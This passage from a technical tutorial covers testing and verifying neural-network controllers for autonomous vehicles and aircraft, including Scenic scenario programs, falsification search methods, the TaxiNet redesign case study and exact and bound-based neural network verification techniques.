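A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that. Nondeterministic automata make counting harder because they may accept the same sequence along several paths, so the number of paths may exceed the number of sequences. With several soft constraints, an algorithm must account for how the preferred sets overlap as well as their sizes.

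Boolean formulas are important in practice because their size grows only in proportion to the number of rules combined. Combining ten rules written as automata with ten states each may instead produce an automaton with ten billion states. Fremont and colleagues therefore give an approximate method based on a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions of Boolean formulas. It still meets the hard and soft constraints exactly, but the cap loosens from $\rho$ to $\rho(1+\varepsilon)(1+\tau)$, where $\tau$ measures how far the sampler deviates from uniform. For $\rho = 1/16$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the cap rises from 0.0625 to 0.086.

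### Describing scenes in Scenic

Control improvisation deals with sequences of symbols from a finite list, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Scenic, the language that Fremont and colleagues designed, describes a probability distribution over whole traffic scenes and over what the drivers in them do. This program describes a braking lead car:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model  # roads, cars, behaviours

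gap   = Range(20, 100)   # distance between the cars (m)
v     = Range(20, 30)    # initial speed of both cars (m/s)
delay = Range(0, 3)      # time until the lead car brakes (s)
brake = Range(0, 1)      # pedal position, 1 = full braking

behavior BrakeSuddenly(wait_time, strength):
    do FollowLaneBehavior() for wait_time seconds
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

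ego  = Car with speed v, with behavior CruiseNetwork
lead = Car following roadDirection from ego for gap,
           with speed v, with requireVisible False,
           with behavior BrakeSuddenly(delay, brake)

require gap >= 10 + 1.4 * v    # hard: start at a safe distance
require[0.75] brake >= 0.9     # soft: mostly emergency braking
```

`Range` draws uniformly from an interval. `CruiseNetwork` stands for a behaviour that the engineer has to supply, which passes measurements to the network and the network's commands to the car. The program does not specify where the ego car starts, so Scenic puts it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. Scenic also requires that objects lie within the map, do not overlap and, unless the program switches this off, are visible from the ego car.

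Scenic enforces a soft requirement only with the stated probability. Here it enforces emergency braking in 75% of the scenes, and a tenth of the remaining scenes include it by chance, so 77.5% of all scenes have it. This assumes that Scenic randomly chooses once per scene whether to enforce the requirement and keeps that choice until it finds a valid scene. If it chose again after each rejected draw, draws on which the requirement was not enforced would be accepted more often, and the share would drop to $0.1/(0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25) = 31\%$. Counting the scenes with emergency braking in a batch shows which share Scenic produces.

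Scenic has no equivalent of the cap $\rho$. How often a scene occurs depends entirely on the distributions in the program, so the engineer has to make sure they are varied enough.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

To generate a scene, Scenic makes all the random choices, checks the requirements and starts again if any of them fails. This is rejection sampling, and the accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines. In the program above, about 69% of draws satisfy the distance rule, and a tenth of those have emergency braking. A scene therefore takes about 11 draws on average, not counting draws that fail for other reasons, such as a lead car beyond the end of the road. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed several hundred draws at most, which took a few seconds.

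Pruning removes hopeless choices before the first draw. Scenic uses the geometry of the map in several ways:

- Containment: the centre of a car 1.8 m wide must be at least 0.9 m from the edge of the road, so Scenic removes a strip of that width on each side.
- Orientation: if a scene needs an oncoming car within 50 m, Scenic keeps only stretches of road with opposing traffic that close.
- Size: if a scene needs several cars side by side, Scenic drops the parts of narrow roads that have no other road nearby to hold the rest.
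- Reachability: a car that must enter a junction within 5 s at no more than 30 m/s has to start within 150 m of it. On a road 2 km long that ends at the junction, this rules out 92.5% of the starting positions.

Each pruning rule removes only positions that could never lead to a valid scene, so the distribution stays the same. In some cases, pruning reduced the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

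*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that rejection sampling can fail even if a valid scene exists, because every draw might violate the constraints. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) avoids this problem by using a solver to find values that satisfy all constraints at once. However, a solver's solutions are not automatically random draws from the intended distribution, so without further work they are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often failures occur.

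### Experiments with generated scenes

Fremont and colleagues tested driving software in closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator. The software, which had a planner and a controller but no perception, turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The program varied the junction, the other car's speed and the moment when the traffic light changed. The cars had to stay more than 5 m apart, and the VerifAI toolkit computed the robustness value of each run. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and about 21% violated the requirement on one map and 17% on the other. The software failed most often at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once. These rates hold only for the distribution of scenarios that the program defines.

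Most of their other experiments concern training data for perception. These results are historical, because SqueezeDet, the network they used to detect cars in images, dates from the 2010s. The experimental design is still useful because it keeps the training set the same size and changes only its composition.

In one experiment, the baseline was 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", an existing dataset made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The team replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another, and averaged the results over eight training runs. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that the network finds.

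| Test images | Training set | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping cars | Original | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| Overlapping cars | 5% replaced | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Original dataset | Original | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| Original dataset | 5% replaced | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on the hard images rose by six points, with no loss of performance on the ordinary ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the eight runs, this gain is probably real, but the small rise in recall could easily be due to chance.

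Another experiment started from a failure, an image of one car in which the network detected three. The team wrote variants of the scene that changed one feature at a time and generated 150 images from each. Changing only the background left precision at 50.5%, while changing the car's model and colour raised it to 80.3%. Further variants suggested that closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered. The team then replaced 400 of the network's 4,000 training images with new scenes of cars close to the camera, which raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4% but lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the same number with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image lowered precision to 78.7%, presumably because the network overfitted to that image.

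### Newer tools

Recent work mostly builds Scenic into larger systems. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses Scenic programs that specify ranges for quantities such as target speed and braking force, so one program covers many tests. *VAST* (2026) adds Scenic to a test toolchain for the driving software Autoware. It prefers Scenic to OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard. OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes individual deterministic cases. Version 2.0 adds constraints but, according to *VAST*, is less suited than Scenic to sampling from distributions.

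Language models can now write the programs that generate scenarios. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at this task. In *SPHINX* (2026), a language model receives a diagnosed weakness of a driving system and plans a scenario that targets it. A validate-and-repair loop then checks that the simulator can run the scenario and that the motion is physically possible. These checks are hard constraints, but they do not control how often each kind of scenario appears. The failure rate on these scenarios is therefore not a valid estimate of the failure rate under a stated environment model.

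### How generation goes wrong

Constraints can rule out almost every sample. If a scenario has ten independent requirements and each holds in half of all draws, about one draw in a thousand satisfies them all. A requirement such as `gap == 80` on a continuous quantity rules out every draw, so the sampler never stops. Defaults can have the same effect. In the version of Scenic that Fremont and colleagues describe, the general default for the viewing distance is 50 m. If an engineer asks for the benchmark's gap of 79 to 100 m but keeps this default and the visibility requirement, the sampler produces no scenes.

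If the number of draws per scene is very high, or keeps rising as the engineer adds requirements, too many draws are being rejected. The engineer can find the cause by switching requirements off one at a time. It often helps to draw only values that already meet the requirement. For example, `brake = Range(0.9, 1)` produces only emergency stops, so none need to be rejected.

Writing the safety requirement as a constraint on the scenario is a more dangerous mistake. `require always` makes Scenic discard any run in which the condition fails, even halfway through. If the condition is that the ego car keeps its distance, Scenic discards every run in which the car gets too close, so the controller passes every test that remains. The safety requirement belongs in a separate monitor that records violations.

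A scenario program can also lose variety without raising an error. In the program above, both cars share the variable `v`, so they always start at the same speed and no test begins with the ego car closing in on the other. Scenic's `resample(v)` would draw a second, independent speed.

Even independent random choices may not produce varied images. The program for the car-detection images chose among 14 types of weather, but its default distribution made rain less likely than sunshine. A network trained on 4,000 of these images had a precision of 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain. The program also used only 13 car models, however many scenes it generated.

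For a controller with a few numerical inputs, the colour of the cars and the weather matter only if they affect the measurements. If they don't, a thousand scenes that differ only in these respects are the same test for the cruise network. Engineers should therefore record the gaps, speeds and relative speeds that the network receives during the runs, and check which parts of the operating domain the runs did not reach.

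## Searching for failures, and using them to choose and retrain a design

A scenario generator chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones. This suits estimating how often a controller fails, but it wastes simulations when failures are rare. Falsification uses the robustness value of each run to decide what to simulate next, so the search moves towards runs that come closer to breaking the requirement. Engineers then use the failures to reject weak designs and retrain networks.

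### The falsification loop

One ARCH-COMP test problem is a car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 (in the model's units) during the first 20 s. The search controls the throttle and the brake for 50 s. No search can vary a pedal at infinitely many instants, so Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the throttle by seven values at evenly spaced times and the brake by three, with a smooth curve through each set. A scenario is then a list of ten numbers, and the loop runs as follows:

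1. Choose ten numbers.
2. Simulate the car and record its speed.
3. Compute the robustness value, here 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 s.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report a counterexample. Otherwise, store the scenario with its value.
5. Use the stored values to choose the next ten numbers and return to step 2, until the simulation budget runs out.

Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards is a near miss, with a robustness value of +0.42. Full throttle at all seven points is a counterexample, with a value of −0.21.

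The choice of signal shape limits what the search can find. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the competition's falsification category, random search found a violation of one gear-change requirement in only one of ten trials when entrants could choose the shape of the pedal signals. When the rules prescribed constant segments with jumps, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 runs on average.

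A counterexample may also be too improbable to matter. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from the search for the most likely failure. That search minimises the robustness value until a run fails, then maximises the probability of the failing scenario under a model of the environment.

### How samplers choose the next scenario

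Uniform sampling requires no assumptions about where failures lie. If a fraction $p$ of scenarios fail, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average, so the method performs badly when $p$ is tiny. For example, breaking the speed limit requires almost full throttle and hardly any braking for 20 s, and random search found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 runs each.

Low-discrepancy sampling spreads the scenarios more evenly. In one dimension, for example, the Halton sequence starts with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, so each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. The method works well if there are few parameters and the failing region is wider than the gaps. With ten parameters, dividing each range into three parts gives 59,049 cells, too many to cover in a practical number of runs.

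Cross-entropy sampling uses the robustness values, which both earlier methods ignore, to change the distribution it draws from. It simulates a batch, keeps perhaps the 10% of runs with the lowest values, fits a new distribution to those and repeats. This assumes that dangerous scenarios cluster in a shape the chosen family of distributions can describe. Once the distribution has narrowed around one kind of failure, the method rarely samples elsewhere and can miss other kinds.

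Simulated annealing proposes moves from the current scenario to a similar one. It always accepts a move that lowers the robustness value, and accepts a move that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search. The search accepts an increase of one unit 37% of the time at $T = 1$, but less than 1% of the time at $T = 0.2$. The method assumes that similar scenarios have similar values. If $T$ falls too quickly, the search gets stuck near a local minimum with a positive value.

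Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness value of untried scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then simulates a scenario with a low predicted value or a high uncertainty. The extra computation is worthwhile when a single simulation takes minutes or hours. The model usually assumes that the value varies smoothly, so sudden jumps make its predictions inaccurate, and with many parameters it needs too many runs to become accurate.

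Plateaus, where the robustness value stays constant, are a problem for every method that relies on these values. For example, a car's gear is a whole number, so the robustness value of a gear requirement can stay at 0.5 over large regions and give the search no direction.

The 2026 competition shows how much the ranking of samplers depends on the problem. In one benchmark, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a reference position, where the magnet must settle quickly. All three methods found a violation in all ten trials, and the table gives the average number of runs before they did.

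| Search method | Signal shape chosen by entrants | Three constant segments |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.6 | 277.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 198.3 | 52.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 366.9 | 75.9 |

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and these figures don't isolate the effect of the samplers. The annealing tool also used a hand-made score, which its developers derived by reverse-engineering each model. The Bayesian tool samples 100 points before it starts to choose them one by one. With constant segments, its median trial needed 83 runs, so at least half of its successes came before any guidance. With random search, the number of runs until the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten trials is uncertain by roughly a third.

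*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents a tool that chooses scenarios by fitting a decision tree to simulated runs. The tool then samples inputs from the ranges defined by the branches that lead to a low predicted value. It falsified 33 of 37 problem instances, but its developers chose the number of initial runs by trial and error, so a new system would probably need extra runs to find a good setting.

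Language models can use information that numerical samplers lack. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave language models the requirement, the names of the signals and the results so far. On the speed requirement, a small model needed 25.2 runs on average and failed in one of ten trials when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values. With the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed 1.4 runs on average and always succeeded. A larger model found violations of six of the 21 requirements on its first simulation in every trial. However, the benchmark has been public for about a decade, so it may have been in the models' training data. On the magnet controller, where the signal names are less informative, the larger model succeeded in only one of ten trials, each limited to 100 runs. It also took about 82 s per run on the transmission benchmark, which is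 worthwhile only if simulations are slow.

### The VerifAI toolkit

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that runs the falsification loop around an existing simulator, which it treats as a black box. It has four parts:

- Feature space: the quantities that may vary, such as positions, weather or controller parameters. The engineer gives them as ranges or as a Scenic program.
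- Samplers: uniform, Halton, simulated annealing, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. Dreossi and colleagues class simulated annealing as "passive", meaning that it uses no feedback from the simulation, although the standard algorithm does.
- Monitor: a program that computes a robustness value or another score for each run.
- Error table: a record with one row per counterexample and one column per feature.

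Dreossi and colleagues used falsification to test a car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. They varied the positions and angles of all objects, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. They found that the car's neural network overlooked the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

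Fuzz testing generates random variations of a scenario without steering them towards failure. Researchers recreated a 2017 accident in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car because stopped traffic hid the two cars from each other. By varying the starting positions, they could work out how early a warning from the junction would have to reach the self-driving car for it to brake in time.

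Parameter synthesis uses the same loop to look for parameters that work. For a network that had to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill, the team varied the training algorithm and the amount of training data. They reversed the sign of the score, so a "counterexample" was a setting that produced a working controller.

Counterexample analysis looks for patterns in the error table. For ordered features such as distance, VerifAI uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features such as colour, it lists the most frequent values. Data augmentation then adds training examples based on the table by picking rows at random, picking the rows most similar to each other, or generating new examples from the principal components.

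### An aircraft that lost the centreline

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took an industrial prototype through the whole process. Boeing's TaxiNet uses a neural network to estimate, from a camera on the right wing, how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many tests started further away, the team checked a weaker requirement:

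$$F_{[0,10]}\, G\,(\text{distance from centreline} \le 1.5\ \text{m})$$

The aircraft has to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second simulation ends.

The search space had six parameters. Three set the starting position and angle: up to 8 m either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30° off its direction. The others were the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud (six options) and the amount of rain. At first, Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not know where the gaps in the training data were. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the repeated experiments.

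Simple random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

Plotting the robustness value against each parameter revealed several causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. The effect of clouds was harder to explain, because TaxiNet did worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am but better at 2 pm.

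The researchers noticed that on clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera image. To test whether this caused the irregular afternoon performance, they fixed the aircraft's position and the clear sky, varied the time of day, and ran the simulator with and without shadows. The irregularity disappeared without shadows. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in the error table, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of tests.

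The researchers also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering controller.

### Retraining on what the search found

For the redesign, the team kept the training set the same size but drew new images from the test scenario. They also tried adding 20% more images to the first of these new sets and training the network further. Fresh simulations gave these results:

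| Training images | Requirement met (%) | Left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 9.1 |
| New random set | 82 | 3.9 |
| New Halton set | 83 | 0.6 |
| New set emphasising the crossing and the runway's start | 86 | 0.5 |
| Random set plus 20% general images | 85 | not given |
| Random set plus 20% images from likely failures | 82 | not given |
| Random set plus 20% images of the crossing | 73 | not given |

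Most of the improvement came from replacing the training set with a varied one. The dependence on time of day and cloud disappeared, though the problem at the crossing remained. If each network had about 4,000 test runs, as the first retrained one did, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83% but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6%.

The attempts to fix the crossing had side effects. The network trained with extra emphasis on the crossing had the best overall score. The aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres. On the rest of the runway, this network did worse than both of the others trained on new sets. Adding images of the crossing to the random set lowered the overall rate from 82% to 73%, while adding the same number of general images raised it to 85%.

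An engineer who looks only at the overall rate, or only at the failures that prompted retraining, will miss such losses. It is safer to compare the old and new networks separately for each part of the operating domain, using fresh scenarios, and to rerun a fixed set of cases the old network handled well. A sound verifier can also supply counterexamples for retraining and confirm that none remain within its model.

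The fresh tests came from the same simulator and runway as the training images, so they don't show how the network would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Choosing between designs

Besides retraining a single network, an engineer can search over designs, treating network size, control period, controller gains and choice of sensor as parameters. For each combination, the engineer trains a controller, searches for failures and discards the design if it violates the safety criterion. The engineer then compares the remaining designs on performance.

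Here are three candidates for the cruise controller, with invented figures. The gain belongs to the inner loop that turns the network's command into throttle. The robustness value is the lowest that a search of 2,000 runs found for each design. The speed error is the average deviation from the set speed in ordinary traffic.

| Design | Layers × neurons | Control period (s) | Sensor error (m) | Gain | Lowest robustness value (m) | Speed error (m/s) |
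|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +2.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 5 × 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 × 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

Design B performs best but breaks the safe-distance rule, so the engineer discards it. Of the remaining designs, C performs better than A. But if the simulator's distances may be wrong by up to 1 m, the engineer should require a margin of at least 1 m, which only A has.

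Combining safety and performance in one score can reverse this. If the score is the robustness value minus ten times the speed error, A gets −8.6, B gets −6.3 and C gets −8.1, so B, the unsafe design, ranks first.

The lowest safety margin found in a search is only an upper limit on the true minimum, so every design needs the same search effort. Otherwise the least-tested design tends to look safest. Testing each new design on the counterexamples from earlier designs first saves time, because a design that fails one of them needs no further search. The best-scoring of many designs also tends to look better than it is, so it needs fresh tests, and any guarantee based on sampling must account for the number of designs tried.

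In *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fabarisov and Cordy (2026) searched among a million possible designs for a mine pump that must switch off when methane reaches a dangerous level. The pump has a conventional controller, not a neural network. The designs differed in how reliable the controller, pump and methane sensor were and in how well these components recovered from faults. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, found the best design seen in the experiments after 130 simulations, fewer than Bayesian optimisation or a genetic algorithm needed.

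That comparison is weak because Fabarisov and Cordy repeated each of the other two searches at least 20 times but did not repeat the reinforcement learning, which takes much more computation. Their reward also subtracts penalties for safety violations from bonuses for budget and use. A design with some violations could therefore score higher than one with none, as in the cruise example, unless the engineer first discards every design that breaks a safety requirement.

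### Failures of the simulator

A guided search moves towards low robustness values whether the controller or the simulator causes them. Unless the engineer rules out negative speeds in the cruise model, a search that controls the lead car's braking over a long enough horizon is likely to settle on runs in which that car reverses.

Other flaws hide failures or create false ones. Fremont and colleagues noticed that their flight simulator seemed to draw rain only above a setting of about 25%. If they had sampled lower settings, they would have recorded dry tests as tests in light rain. In the 2026 competition, the organisers' checks did not confirm some of the counterexamples from the tool FalCAuN. The tool examines signals at separate points in time, so it can miss a condition that is briefly true between two points.

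Engineers should replay each counterexample with a smaller time step and, if possible, in a second simulator. They should also check whether the motion is physically possible. For TaxiNet, only photographs from a real runway could show whether real shadows confuse the network as simulated ones do.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. If one scenario in 5,000 leads to failure, 1,500 random runs have a 74% chance of missing every such scenario. Guided search may do better, but its success depends on assumptions about the robustness value that nobody has checked for the system in question. In ten trials on the transmission car's speed limit, the annealing tool found no violation, even though holding the throttle fully open breaks the limit and the tool's hand-made score rewarded high throttle and low braking.

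Another benchmark, a steam condenser with a neural controller, shows that agreement between tools can be misleading. None of the tools run on it in 2026 found a violation. One of them, Part-X, estimates the share of the input space that leads to failure, and its upper bound for freely shaped inputs was 0.00 at 95% confidence. But in 2025 another tool, FReaK, which was not entered in 2026, had reported violations in all ten of its trials, after an average of 45 simulations.

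## Proving bounds on what the network can output

Once random tests and guided search stop finding failures, an engineer can attempt a proof. The first one concerns the network alone, without the plant. The engineer chooses a box $B$, which gives each network input an interval, and a linear condition on the output. The verifier then has to show that the condition holds for every input in the box:

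$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in B.$$

The contract for the cruise network has this form, apart from the case of equality. It limits the commanded acceleration to 0.9 m/s², so $F(x) = 0.9 - \pi(x)$. The contract's assumptions set sides of the box, such as an ego speed of at most 34.3 m/s and a gap of at least 58.3 m.

Requirements with "if" can also be expressed this way. For example, if the command must be negative whenever the gap is below 60 m, then every input must satisfy either $D_{rel} - 60 \ge 0$ or $-\pi(x) > 0$. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN accepts such a requirement once it has divided the box into parts and proved one of the alternatives on each part. If the conditions are joined by "and", α,β-CROWN proves each of them separately.

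### Why the problem is hard, and when it is not

The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern of ReLU neurons form a region with flat sides, and the network is linear within it. Checking a linear condition on one such region is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly, but a network can have very many regions.

The problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. One can see this by translating such a puzzle into a network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU that does so for 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true, each with three true-or-false variables. The translation can work like this:

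- Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- A clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. For inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The first network output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, $y_2$, adds up these terms, so $y_2 \le 0$ rules out half-true variables.

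The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness has little bearing on a small controller. The translation needs one input per variable, but the cruise network has only five inputs, and two of them, the set speed and the time gap, stay constant. With three varying inputs, a layer of 20 neurons can divide the input space into at most $1 + 20 + 190 + 1140 = 1351$ regions, far fewer than the $2^{20}$ (about a million) conceivable patterns. Later layers can divide these regions further, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers the total grows only polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. NP-completeness does not make every large case hard either. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which have up to 100 inputs.

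### Case splitting only when necessary

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for ReLU networks. SMT solvers decide whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic has a solution. The solver receives the network, the input box and the negation of the property, and searches for an input in the box that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds for the whole box.

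Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex allows the input and output of a ReLU to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs do not resolve the inconsistency.

The absolute value gives a small example, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Suppose we want to prove that $|x| < 1.5$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The solver looks for a violation, with $f_1$ and $f_2$ as the outputs of the two neurons:

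1. Without the ReLU conditions, $x = 0$, $f_1 = 1$, $f_2 = 0.5$ gives the required sum of 1.5.
2. But $f_1$ should equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. The solver repairs this by moving $x$ to 1.
3. Now $f_2$ should be $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. Lowering it to 0 makes the sum too small, and moving $x$ to −0.5 breaks the first neuron again.
4. The solver splits the first neuron. If it is on, $x \ge 0$, so the second neuron is off and the sum is $x \le 1$. If it is off, the sum is $-x \le 1$. Neither case reaches 1.5, which proves the property.

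One split was enough, although two neurons have four on-off patterns. NeuralSAT, a current tool, adds a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of on-off choices leads to a contradiction, the tool records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact method hands the whole problem to an optimiser for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's sum $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ then satisfies

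$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le u\,\delta, \qquad z \le s - l(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $z = s$. With $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $z = 0$, and the second then requires $s \le 0$. Neurons that are always on or always off within the box need no $\delta$. The optimiser minimises $F$ under these constraints, and the property holds if the minimum is positive.

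Such optimisers start by letting each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, then restrict it to whole numbers step by step. How well this works depends on $l$ and $u$. At $s = 0$, the relaxed constraints allow $z$ to reach 0.5 if the limits are −1 and 1, but 500 if an engineer has entered −1000 and 1000 as a precaution. The encoding with wider limits is still correct, but the optimiser may need far more steps.

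Li and colleagues point out that exact methods of this kind make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of simple calculations at once. They also note that integer programming suits only relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type neurons. α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming for some smaller networks, with tight limits from the faster method described next.

### Bounds from intervals and from lines

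The simple verifier in the first section used interval propagation, which bounds each neuron separately and takes very little computation. For $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$, it gives $[0, 1]$ for each neuron and $[0, 2]$ for their sum, because it ignores how the two neurons are related.

Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The verifier CROWN introduced the version on which α,β-CROWN builds. If $u \le 0$, the output is zero, and if $l \ge 0$, it equals $s$. Otherwise,

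$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(s - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

For $|x|$, both sums range from −1 to 1, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$, which add up to 1, the true maximum. The lower lines add up to $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x$. Equal slopes give the true minimum of 0, but $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ give a lower bound of −1, which is worse than the interval bound. α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

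This method also gives an exact upper bound for the function $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3$ from the first section, where interval bounds gave only $y \le 4$. On $[0,1]$, the second neuron equals $x$ and the upper line for the first is also $x$, so they cancel and leave $y \le 3$.

In a deep network, the procedure runs backwards from the output:

1. Write $F$ as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
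2. To obtain a lower bound, replace each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Express the result in terms of the layer before, using that layer's weights, and repeat until only the inputs remain. This gives $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$.
4. Find the smallest value of this linear formula over the box by taking the lower end of each interval whose coefficient is positive and the upper end of the others.

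Step 2 needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. The verifier finds them by treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

### Branch and bound

The lines match the minimum and maximum of $|x|$, but they enclose the whole area between 0 and 1, not just the V-shaped graph. If the verifier splits the interval at 0, one neuron is on and the other is off in each half, so the bounds equal the function itself, $x$ on the right and $-x$ on the left.

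A network with two inputs shows when such splits become necessary. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The true maximum is 2. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 4. The upper lines add up to $x_1 + 2$, which gives 3. Dividing the square into four equal squares, and dividing again those that remain undecided, brings the bound closer:

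| Rounds of splitting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on $y$ | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 | 2.0625 |

The verifier proves $y \le 2.1$ in four rounds, computing bounds for 29 squares in total. After each of the first three rounds, only the two squares at the corners $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ remain undecided. Proving $y \le 2.01$ takes seven rounds and 53 squares. The property $y \le 2$ is also true, but this procedure never proves it, because the upper bounds it computes for the corner squares are always slightly above 2.

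Splitting neurons instead settles even that case. With both neurons on, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. With only one on, $y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, which is also at most 2, and with both off, $y$ is 0. A network has finitely many on-off patterns, so splitting neurons always finishes in exact arithmetic, though it may take a very long time.

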